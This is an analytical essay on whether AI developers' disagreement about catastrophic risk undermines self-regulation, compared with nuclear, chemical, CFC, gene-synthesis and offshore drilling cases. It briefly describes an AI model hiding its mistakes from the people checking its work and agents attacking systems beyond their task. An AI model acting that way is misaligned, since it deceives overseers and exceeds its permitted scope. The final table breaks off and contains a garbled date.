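# Disagreement about catastrophic risk among frontier AI developers, and what it means for a common safety standard

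## Why would self-regulation need companies to agree about the danger?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Some of their leaders and staff think these models could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or, at the extreme, human extinction. Others think this is unlikely or that the real danger lies elsewhere. The disagreement matters more because the companies still write many of the safety rules themselves. Some scholars of regulation argue that an industry regulates itself well only when its members share norms about what they owe the public. If AI developers can share such norms only when they agree about the danger, their disagreement is a serious obstacle to any common safety standard.

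*Marking Their Own Homework* (Bowen, 2017) repeats a standard definition of industry self-regulation, in which an industry-level organisation, rather than a government or a single firm, sets and enforces rules for firms' conduct. For Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, the rules must also go beyond what the law already requires.

The number of frontier developers in late 2026 depends on the definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put it at roughly five. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Meta and xAI compete with them. An international comparison must also include Mistral in France and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These firms work under different laws. No Chinese developer reached the top three in the Future of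 Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on safety, but its reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires.

The debate concerns two kinds of danger, and a company can take one very seriously while dismissing the other. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause harm, as when someone without laboratory training gets a model to guide them through making a pathogen. Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. For example, a model trained to pass checks on its work might learn to hide its mistakes from the people checking, and keep hiding them once it runs something important. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) draws a similar line between malicious use and malfunction. It counts loss of human control as a malfunction and notes that experts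 disagree on how likely or how near that is.

Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released theirs around the start of 2025, Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies were all using different names for these policies. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that the frameworks also lack the settled terms and practices of fields such as aviation and medical devices.

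### One reputation for the whole industry

In a simple market, a company that wants profit would not accept rules the law does not impose, because rivals who skipped the expense could undercut it. Lenox attributes the incentive to self-regulate to outside pressure, above all the threat of regulation, but also boycotts, lawsuits and protests. Firms have a reason to respond to this pressure together because outsiders usually cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they blame the whole industry or its largest and most visible firm. If outsiders could tell the difference, each careful firm could earn its own reward without an association.

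Lenox and his colleagues call the result a "reputation commons". Companies in an industry share its reputation much as fishers share a fishery, and any one of them can ruin it. The standard example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Investors marked down other chemical companies as well. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that in the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. *Voluntary Codes*, a collection edited by Kernaghan Webb, records a complaint by Jean Bélanger, who headed the Canadian chemical producers' association, that a blunder by even a paint or plating company would produce headlines against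 chemicals in general.

A commons invites free riding. Every firm gains from a better reputation whether or not it paid for the improvement, so each does best if the others pay. Forming an association brings further trouble. Firms with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable badge, so they join (economists call this adverse selection), and once a firm has the badge it has less reason to make an effort (moral hazard). Lenox sorts firms by two questions, whether they join the scheme and whether they really restrain themselves:

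| Type of firm | Joins the scheme? | Restrains itself? | Likely examples in the US chemical industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Yes | Yes | Large firms centred on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont |
| Laggard | Yes | No | Dirtier firms in the dirtier branches |
| Loner | No | Yes | Very visible or foreign firms with their own reasons to be clean |
| Free rider | No | No | Small firms, or firms that make few chemicals |

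Leading companies tolerate laggards and free riders because the leaders would lose most if the industry's reputation collapsed. They also have few ways to retaliate, since antitrust law stops them from boycotting a careless rival or raising its prices. That leaves expulsion from the scheme, which works on laggards, who want to be seen as members, but not on free riders, who never joined.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the analysis to AI. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has a stake in finding that developers will not restrain themselves on their own, but the problem he describes is a familiar one. One developer's carelessness could bring public anger and harsh regulation down on all of them, and in such a competitive market each has reason to cut corners and let its rivals bear most of the consequences.

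### Industrial morality

The discussion so far has treated firms as purely self-interested. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, objected that economics focuses on individual behaviour and neglects that of groups, and that theorists of regulation had dismissed self-regulation too early. One of the five angles from which they examined it was industrial morality, meaning an industry's shared norms about what its members owe the public. On this view, an industry association can change managers' goals as well as their fears.

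King and Lenox, who set out the idea in order to test it, describe how that could happen. A code of conduct states new values, managers build them into routines, and the routines eventually change what the firm regards as its business. After a firm adopts a code on emergency planning, for instance, a plant's managers can come to count the neighbouring town among their responsibilities. Embarrassment also helps, because a chief executive feels it when their firm comes last in a comparison shown privately to other chief executives, even if no penalty follows. Members also copy methods from one another that save money.

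Self-regulation needs companies to agree about the danger because a shared duty of care requires them to agree on what they must prevent. Nuclear operators can agree to prevent damage to a reactor's core because they all accept that it can happen and would be terrible. AI developers could all sign a promise to be responsible without sharing a goal, if some had runaway systems in mind and others had only fraud and malware.

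Peer pressure also depends on companies agreeing about the danger. An executive who accepts that the hazard is real takes a rival's criticism as a reproach, while one who thinks it is imaginary suspects the rival of trying to slow him down. That suspicion has some basis, since Lenox notes that some antitrust experts see self-regulation as a way for leading firms to force out cheaper rivals.

Members also have to recognise a breach. Suppose a developer runs a powerful new model inside the company for months, with wide access to its own computers and little monitoring. A rival who worries about misalignment would consider that a serious lapse, but one who worries only about misuse by customers may see no lapse, since no customer has used the model. Other members cannot shame the developer into changing its conduct if half the industry considers that conduct normal.

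Differences of belief can also cause harm when nobody is cheating. Trout discusses the unilateralist's curse, a problem named by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Suppose several developers all want only the public good, and each judges separately whether a model is safe to release. The model is released if even one of them judges it safe, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. If five developers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real developers' errors are surely not independent, which changes the figure, but the risk is still higher than it would be with a single developer.

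Firms might, however, agree about the danger to themselves without agreeing about the danger to the world. A developer that finds talk of extinction absurd may still fear the law Congress would pass soon after a rival caused a disaster. Whether this narrower agreement is enough for self-regulation is partly a historical question, and theorists repeatedly cite the same two industries.

### The nuclear operators

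In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) reports that American utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, at a loss of billions of dollars. The accident convinced the surviving operators that another one anywhere could put them all out of business. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from that predicament. Within the year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants.

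INPO inspects plants, collects good practice and sends operators report cards with recommendations. It relies mostly on peer pressure, and Rees, whose book has a chapter on industrial morality, considers its record a surprising success for what he calls communitarian regulation. Trout recounts an early example of how closely operators watched each other. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and when the case began to expose embarrassing facts about both companies, other plant owners pressured them and they abruptly settled. The owners showed real solidarity, but in this case it protected the industry's image.

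Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, a digest of a news report from April 2026. INPO is the case that best fits the theory of industrial morality. Its members agreed about both the physical hazard and the threat to their business, and they built an institution in which engineers judged other engineers by a common standard.

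INPO also had the backing of an insurer and a regulator that could penalise operators. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke a licence. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Trout, drawing on Rees, adds that INPO got one plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damning information to the regulator. According to a National Academies study of human factors in nuclear safety, the NRC was itself considering stricter rules on management in the years when the industry organised. The operators therefore had a good idea of what would follow if they failed to regulate themselves.

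Self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may not survive a change in membership. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. Unlike the start-ups, the utilities that founded INPO had lived through Three Mile Island together.

### The chemical manufacturers

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, which the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in October 1989 and required all its members to join. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. On paper it was a full statement of industrial morality, with obligations to neighbours, workers, suppliers and customers.

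Responsible Care's codes specified which procedures firms should have but let each firm choose its own targets. Each company graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the form, and no outsider checked it. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Responsible Care is therefore a useful test of whether norms alone can govern an industry, because it had codes, meetings and peer pressure and almost nothing else. If they can, members should have reduced their pollution faster than non-members.

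To find out, King and Lenox took the pollution reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency and matched them to data on employment. This gave them 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. The authors weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for thousands of times more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then had to separate badly run plants from plants that were merely big or in a dirty trade. For each branch of the industry in each year they estimated how emissions rise with the number of employees, and scored every plant by its distance from that estimate:

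relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch

A positive score means a plant is dirtier than its peers. A firm's overall score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by each plant's share of the firm's production.

Large, well-known firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, as the theory of the reputation commons predicts. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to be members, as were firms in the more polluting sectors, so membership had attracted the firms that most needed protection from criticism.

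Membership in Responsible Care brought no visible improvement. When King and Lenox compared firms with one another, members improved their relative score more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which compared each firm with its own past record, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left during the period and the model could estimate the effect only from those that did. The data therefore count against the claim that the programme made its members cleaner, and only weakly support the claim that it made them worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the acceleration came from firms outside the programme, while members improved at about the same pace as before.

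King and Lenox give reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously than others did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Routine emissions are also a poor guide to rare accidents, which the codes covered too. Their statistical models explain only a small part of why some firms improved and others did not.

Andrew King and Michael Barnett later studied share prices after chemical accidents. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King explains that competitors' losses after one firm's accident became much smaller once Responsible Care began. The programme had repaired the industry's shared reputation while its members' conduct stayed the same. An association formed to protect an industry's reputation can succeed without reducing the hazard, so a shared fear of scandal looks like a poor substitute for a shared fear of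 the hazard itself.

### Do penalties do the work?

Many economists have a simpler explanation for why INPO worked and Responsible Care failed, which is that only INPO could punish its members. King and Lenox lean toward this view. They point out that INPO dealt with fewer firms, that regulation had dulled price competition among them, and that INPO had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They hypothesize that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions controlled by "informed outsiders", because insiders may go easy on friends or use penalties against rivals, and outsiders who lack information cannot tell whom to punish. Wolak and Taylor, comparing how regulators handle risk in nuclear power and finance, also credit INPO's comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives.

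Lenox and Jennifer Nash found further evidence when they compared four trade-association self-regulation programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that kept out the more polluting firms had a history of expelling members, which Lenox and Nash think probably explains the difference. The chemical industry seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. By 2002, it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

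Writers on AI mostly doubt that self-regulation alone is enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that it would probably not suffice for frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. Some of the mechanisms it examines need a trusted third party, and regulated firms cannot serve as their own. It allows that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better. By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all come to want outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

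Disagreement about catastrophic risk matters much less if companies comply with a standard to avoid penalties. A developer that thinks misalignment is a fantasy would still monitor its models if its licence or insurance depended on it, just as a motorist who thinks the speed limit is silly still slows down for a speed camera.

However, these two cases cannot settle whether self-regulation needs companies to agree about the danger. INPO had both shared norms and penalties. Responsible Care had written norms but no penalties, and King and Lenox measured its members' emissions, not their managers' beliefs. Their result shows that a code and some meetings are not enough, but not whether penalties would have worked at INPO if operators had not believed a reactor could melt down.

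Aviation safety also depends partly on withholding punishment. An American pilot who makes an inadvertent mistake can report it in confidence to NASA, which has no power to penalise anyone, and gets limited immunity by filing promptly. A pilot who has used the system writes in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* that people volunteer such reports only when they believe the knowledge will make flying safer. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also consider industry consortia key to the safety records of aviation and nuclear power. They use four lessons from each industry to make two recommendations for national regulators and five for AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up. They argue that voluntary schemes can apply firms' own expertise to new risks. A regulator has trouble obtaining that expertise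 through the threat of fines if the people who have it would rather not share it.

Somebody also has to write the rule that penalties enforce. Although Trout has faith in insurers, he lists "differing worldviews" among the obstacles to AI developers policing one another, along with antitrust law and mistrust between competitors. The dispute is over how large that obstacle is. On Gunningham and Rees's account, developers who disagree about the hazard lack what makes self-regulation binding, whereas on King and Lenox's, the disagreement is a minor difficulty in drafting the rule, and a capable outsider with the power to punish can overcome it.

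## What happened in other industries whose firms disputed the hazard?

Three other industries come closer than the nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers to showing what open disagreement about a hazard does to a safety standard. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons argued for over a decade that the evidence against their product was too weak to justify giving it up. Companies that make DNA to order disagreed over how carefully to check what their customers were buying. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico all knew that wells can blow out, but some guarded against that danger much more carefully than others.

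### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Losing ozone lets more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reach the ground.

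DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, while DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

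Companies that bought CFCs began to abandon them before the science was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. Other consumer brands followed, and US federal agencies then banned non-essential aerosol uses. European governments rejected the American approach, and European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban. After that, DuPont insisted that any further controls be international.

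When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the ban to other uses, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The evidence then favoured the Alliance for a while, as reports by the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the forecast loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. A company could honestly doubt the hazard in those years, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

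British scientists undermined this position in 1985 when they reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the standard models with up-to-date production figures and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. European producers suspected that the company had secretly made a breakthrough on substitutes.

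In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont, the main producer, supported the treaty while still maintaining publicly that the science justified a cap on production, not an immediate cut. It therefore accepted a binding standard before it accepted the assessment of the danger behind it.

DuPont accepted that account six months later. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company did not intend to stop making CFCs, because the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists working with NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Earlier models had not predicted such losses until well in the future. McFarland was the only panel member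 from industry. He and Steed advised the company to end almost all production, senior managers agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted that three senators had recently embarrassed the company with a letter reminding it of its old promise. DuPont denied that the letter had any effect.

### Did the evidence or the money change DuPont's mind?

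DuPont said that it had followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, also gives scientists the main role. He argues that an international network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials collected the findings and took them to governments and manufacturers, and that the network changed everyone else's position by influencing the United States and DuPont.

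Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the important decision in 1986 and that money had much to do with it. The two most common CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and large discounts for big customers. The expected substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard enough to make that few firms could compete, but no customer would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale. DuPont therefore needed governments to restrict CFCs, and it wanted the restrictions to bind its European rivals as well.

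Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the Ozone Trends Panel neither proved the case against CFCs conclusively nor prescribed a policy. DuPont could have kept defending the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most industries that used CFCs did after reading the same report. He argues that DuPont saw which way regulation was going and moved first so it could help design an orderly phase-out. It had already spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and it committed over $30 million more in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

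Profit explains why DuPont was the first producer to accept a phase-out better than it explains when it did so. DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the 1970s and had shelved them when the forecasts of ozone loss fell. It had revived the programme by 1986, yet its chairman was still refusing a phase-out two weeks before the panel reported. The large European producers had the same long-term interest in a market for substitutes, and France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Most likely, each new finding made strict regulation more probable, and the prospect of regulation made the substitutes worth selling. In 1988 the scientific evidence and DuPont's financial interest both favoured a phase-out, so the case cannot show what DuPont would have done if accepting the science would have ruined the company.

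CFCs were also a small part of the business of the firms that gave them up. They brought in $600 million a year for DuPont, around 2% of its sales. Hoechst, the largest German producer, earned 0.5% of its turnover from them. It endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, set itself a deadline of 1995 and finished in 1994. In June 1990, sixteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, governments meeting in London revised the treaty to end CFC production by 2000. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995.

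### Gene synthesis

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA sequences that researchers order online, then ship them by mail. The danger is that somebody could order the genes of a virus. In 2002, researchers in New York State assembled infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. By then many suppliers were comparing orders with lists of known pathogens, but their methods varied and a few firms refused to screen.

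The companies quarrelled over what should happen after the software finds a match. Many matches are false alarms, because harmless and dangerous microbes share ordinary "housekeeping" genes. The International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), a group of five German firms, had drafted a code under which a human expert would examine each match and the company would investigate the customer if the match was worrying. In the summer of 2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed replacing the experts with a computer that would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would miss any threat not on the list.

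*Nature* described the dispute as a "standards war" in *Keeping Genes Out Of Terrorists' Hands* (2009). Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, told the journal that a company with a lower standard could pull the others down in "a race to the bottom". Maurer was not a neutral observer, because he had helped write the IASB's code. Other firms also disliked the automated scheme because it was weaker than what many of them already did, and its supporters had withdrawn it by September.

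The industry still ended up with two standards. The IASB finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November. GeneArt attended but did not commit, and DNA2.0 stayed away. In Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* (2009), John Mulligan of Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American supplier that had screened orders for years, said the companies might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing". Sixteen days after the meeting, Blue Heron, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and two other firms announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol.

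Mulligan was right about the content. The protocol also required human review of suspicious orders, so the two companies that had wanted to remove the experts committed to employing them. Jonathan Tucker compared the two documents in *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) and found only minor differences. The main dispute was over who would be in charge. Blue Heron and GeneArt objected that the IASB would leave technical decisions to an expert group independent of the companies. The IGSC's five members, which held more than 80% of the world market, wrote their protocol in private and kept control of future changes, which worried smaller firms.

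These companies disagreed about how much checking the danger justified, partly because of cost, though none denied that a terrorist might order DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that human review was expensive at a time when the price of DNA was falling. Tucker thought screening was so cheap that no supplier could undercut the others by skipping it, while large customers such as AstraZeneca already required their suppliers to screen. He probably understated the expense, since the two biggest suppliers had tried to avoid it. But they gave up within about two months, which suggests that the saving was not worth a dispute with the rest of the industry.

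The next threat to the standard came from the US government. On 27 November 2009 it published draft guidance for a screening method called Best Match, which flags an order only if the sequence resembles an officially listed pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. The method would miss dangerous organisms that were not on the lists. At a scientific workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies which preferred fast, cheap screening would adopt the government's method and that competitors would have to follow. The final guidance, issued in October 2010, was still voluntary. It dropped the minimum length for the orders it covered but kept Best Match. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of biosecurity policy, judged it weaker and narrower than the companies' own protocols.

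The companies kept stricter standards than the government. The IGSC's updated 2017 protocol still required human review and covered more organisms than the American list. The consortium now has 36 member companies, with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). Its record in practice is harder to judge. In a 2024 test that Epstein and his co-authors describe, 36 of 38 suppliers provided DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened them correctly.

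Biologists and security experts still disagree about the hazard. Epstein and colleagues describe one camp that regards screening requirements as largely for show, a second that values them because they protect suppliers from liability and scandal, and a third that fears an engineered pandemic. A supplier can follow the same protocol whether it wants to avoid liability and scandal or prevent a pandemic. People outside the industry have had more trouble agreeing on a compulsory rule. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, but the Trump administration withdrew the policy in May 2025, and no replacement had appeared by June 2026.

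### Offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and the oil spill became the largest in American waters. The presidential commission that investigated the accident published its report in January 2011, including a chapter on how the oil companies managed safety, *Changing Business as Usual*.

Operators in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, so the industry must have known that blowouts were a real danger. The companies differed in which dangers they measured and spent money to reduce. Safety engineers distinguish occupational safety, which concerns falls, sprains and other injuries to individual workers, from process safety, which concerns the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions and blowouts. BP worked hard on occupational safety and reported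 that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999.

In the same decade BP had a series of accidents of the other kind. Its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three dangerous failures within two weeks in 2000. A corroded gas line burst on a North Sea platform in 2003. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170, and a year later a badly maintained pipeline in Alaska leaked over 200,000 gallons of oil. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers at Texas City had measured and rewarded personal safety but neglected the larger hazards. They had also cut the budget while much of the refinery was in disrepair. BP probably both misjudged these hazards and made a commercial choice to neglect them, and the two are hard to separate when overlooking a hazard saves money.

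The commission contrasted BP with ExxonMobil and Shell. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon introduced an eleven-element management system that now covers all its staff and contractors. Shell prepared a "safety case" for its rigs, even in the United States, where the law did not require one. A safety case identifies each hazard and the barriers against it. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own executives and reports, and a former Shell manager had accused the company of ignoring his warnings before two men died on one of its platforms in 2003. BP's drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent until the night of the blowout.

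The common standards came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly been set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. The Interior Department often turned API's standards into regulations, so the federal rules were weak too. At the time of the accident, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that seals a well, or on the pressure test that shows whether the seal is holding.

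API was also the industry's chief lobbyist, and for years it opposed a rule that would have required every operator to have a full safety management system. Many of these companies already worked under such systems in the North Sea. The commission pointed out that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the employers were the same. Death rates mostly reflect everyday accidents, so they are an imperfect guide to the risk of a blowout. But the gap suggests that a company's conduct depends heavily on the rules where it is working. The Interior Department announced the requirement in September 2010, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar one.

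The commission wanted the oil companies to create a body like INPO to supplement stronger government oversight. It reasoned that one careless operator could now ruin the whole industry, that the companies could afford such a body, and that they drilled on federal property only with the government's permission. A commentary in Oil & Gas Journal said the idea had merit but listed the difficulties. Drilling technology varies more than reactor technology does, oil companies face stricter antitrust limits on acting together than regulated utilities do, and they have trade secrets to protect.

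API responded in 2011 by founding the Center for Offshore Safety, which promotes audits of companies' safety management systems and shares lessons among its members. The commission had just criticised API for both setting safety standards and lobbying, but API kept the center inside its own organisation, whereas nuclear operators keep INPO separate from their lobby. The oil companies also formed ventures to contain future spills. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that the commission thought these ventures had prepared only for another accident like the last one.

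### What the disputes did to the standards

Disagreement did not prevent a standard in any of these industries. It delayed controls on CFCs by a decade or more and made the first treaty weaker than the evidence soon required. It split the gene-synthesis industry between two codes, but their requirements for companies were nearly the same. In the offshore industry, the association needed a standard that nearly all its members would accept, so the standard was weak and came late.

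The firms did not need to agree about the hazard before they accepted a common rule. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol while it still denied that the science required a cut. DNA suppliers follow a common protocol although experts disagree about whether it prevents anything. Oil companies with very different safety cultures all had to adopt management systems once the government required them. Law, or the threat of it, was much of the reason firms accepted the rule in the CFC and oil cases, which favours King and Lenox's view that capable outsiders matter more than shared norms. Gene synthesis fits that view less well, because the companies agreed on human review without a law compelling them and kept it when the government recommended something weaker.

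Cost may explain the pattern better than belief does. Checking DNA orders added little to suppliers' expenses, and the industry settled its argument within months, without waiting for a disaster. Replacing CFCs or overhauling how a rig was managed was expensive, and firms resisted until the ozone hole or a platform fire made resistance even more expensive. However, cost and belief are hard to separate here, because the companies with the most to lose also found the evidence weakest, and historians know their beliefs mainly from public statements and interviews.

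These three cases show that firms can share a standard without first agreeing about the danger, but they cannot show how often disagreement prevents one. All three are well known partly because something came of them, and an industry whose members argued until everyone lost interest would leave less of a record. The cases were also favourable in some respects, since instruments could measure ozone and five companies controlled most of the gene-synthesis market. Maxwell and Briscoe warned against expecting the Montreal Protocol's success to be repeated with climate change, where a few industries would bear the costs of action and the benefits would be spread thinly. Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has only a handful of leading producers, but the disputed product is most of the business for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas CFCs were never most of DuPont's.

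## How far do the leaders of AI companies disagree about catastrophic risk today?

Several leaders of AI companies have written long public essays about how their products could go wrong. These essays are better evidence of what the leaders believe than DuPont's managers left of their own beliefs, but the leaders also want to impress investors, recruits and legislators, so they may privately be more afraid than they sound, or less.

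### What each leader fears

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the risks of AI as loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two developments had made him more worried by September of that year. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe.

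Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council the same month that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now asks for "extreme caution" and fears that nobody is prepared for what will follow if machine intelligence keeps rising this fast.

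In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis says that frontier models already threaten cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological risks may emerge soon, and that keeping control of self-improving systems is a problem further ahead. In October he called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

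Elon Musk, who controls xAI, tends to mix grim forecasts with jokes. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that when he was asked about the danger of AI at a conference in September 2026, he answered that we are all going to die anyway. Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reports that in early December he named AI, along with natural disaster and world war, as something that could always bring humanity to the edge of extinction.

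Meta's leaders talk more about who will hold power. In his July 2025 memo *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg accepted that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", but his main worry was that companies would use it to automate work centrally and replace much of society instead of putting it in everyone's hands. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, objected in November 2026 to a "handover" of society to AI.

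Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called in late 2025 for a "humanist superintelligence" with firm limits on its autonomy. Arthur Mensch of Mistral is the sceptic of the group. In 2024 he told The New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every mental task) was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. A year later he said he was more concerned that people would lose skills by leaving their thinking to machines.

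| Leader | Probability stated | Danger stressed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Losing control of AI that improves itself, and misuse | Number 2025, fears September 2026 |
| Altman (OpenAI) | None given | Decisions that people cannot understand or control | September 2026 |
| Pachocki (OpenAI) | None given | A rise in machine intelligence too fast to prepare for | September 2026 |
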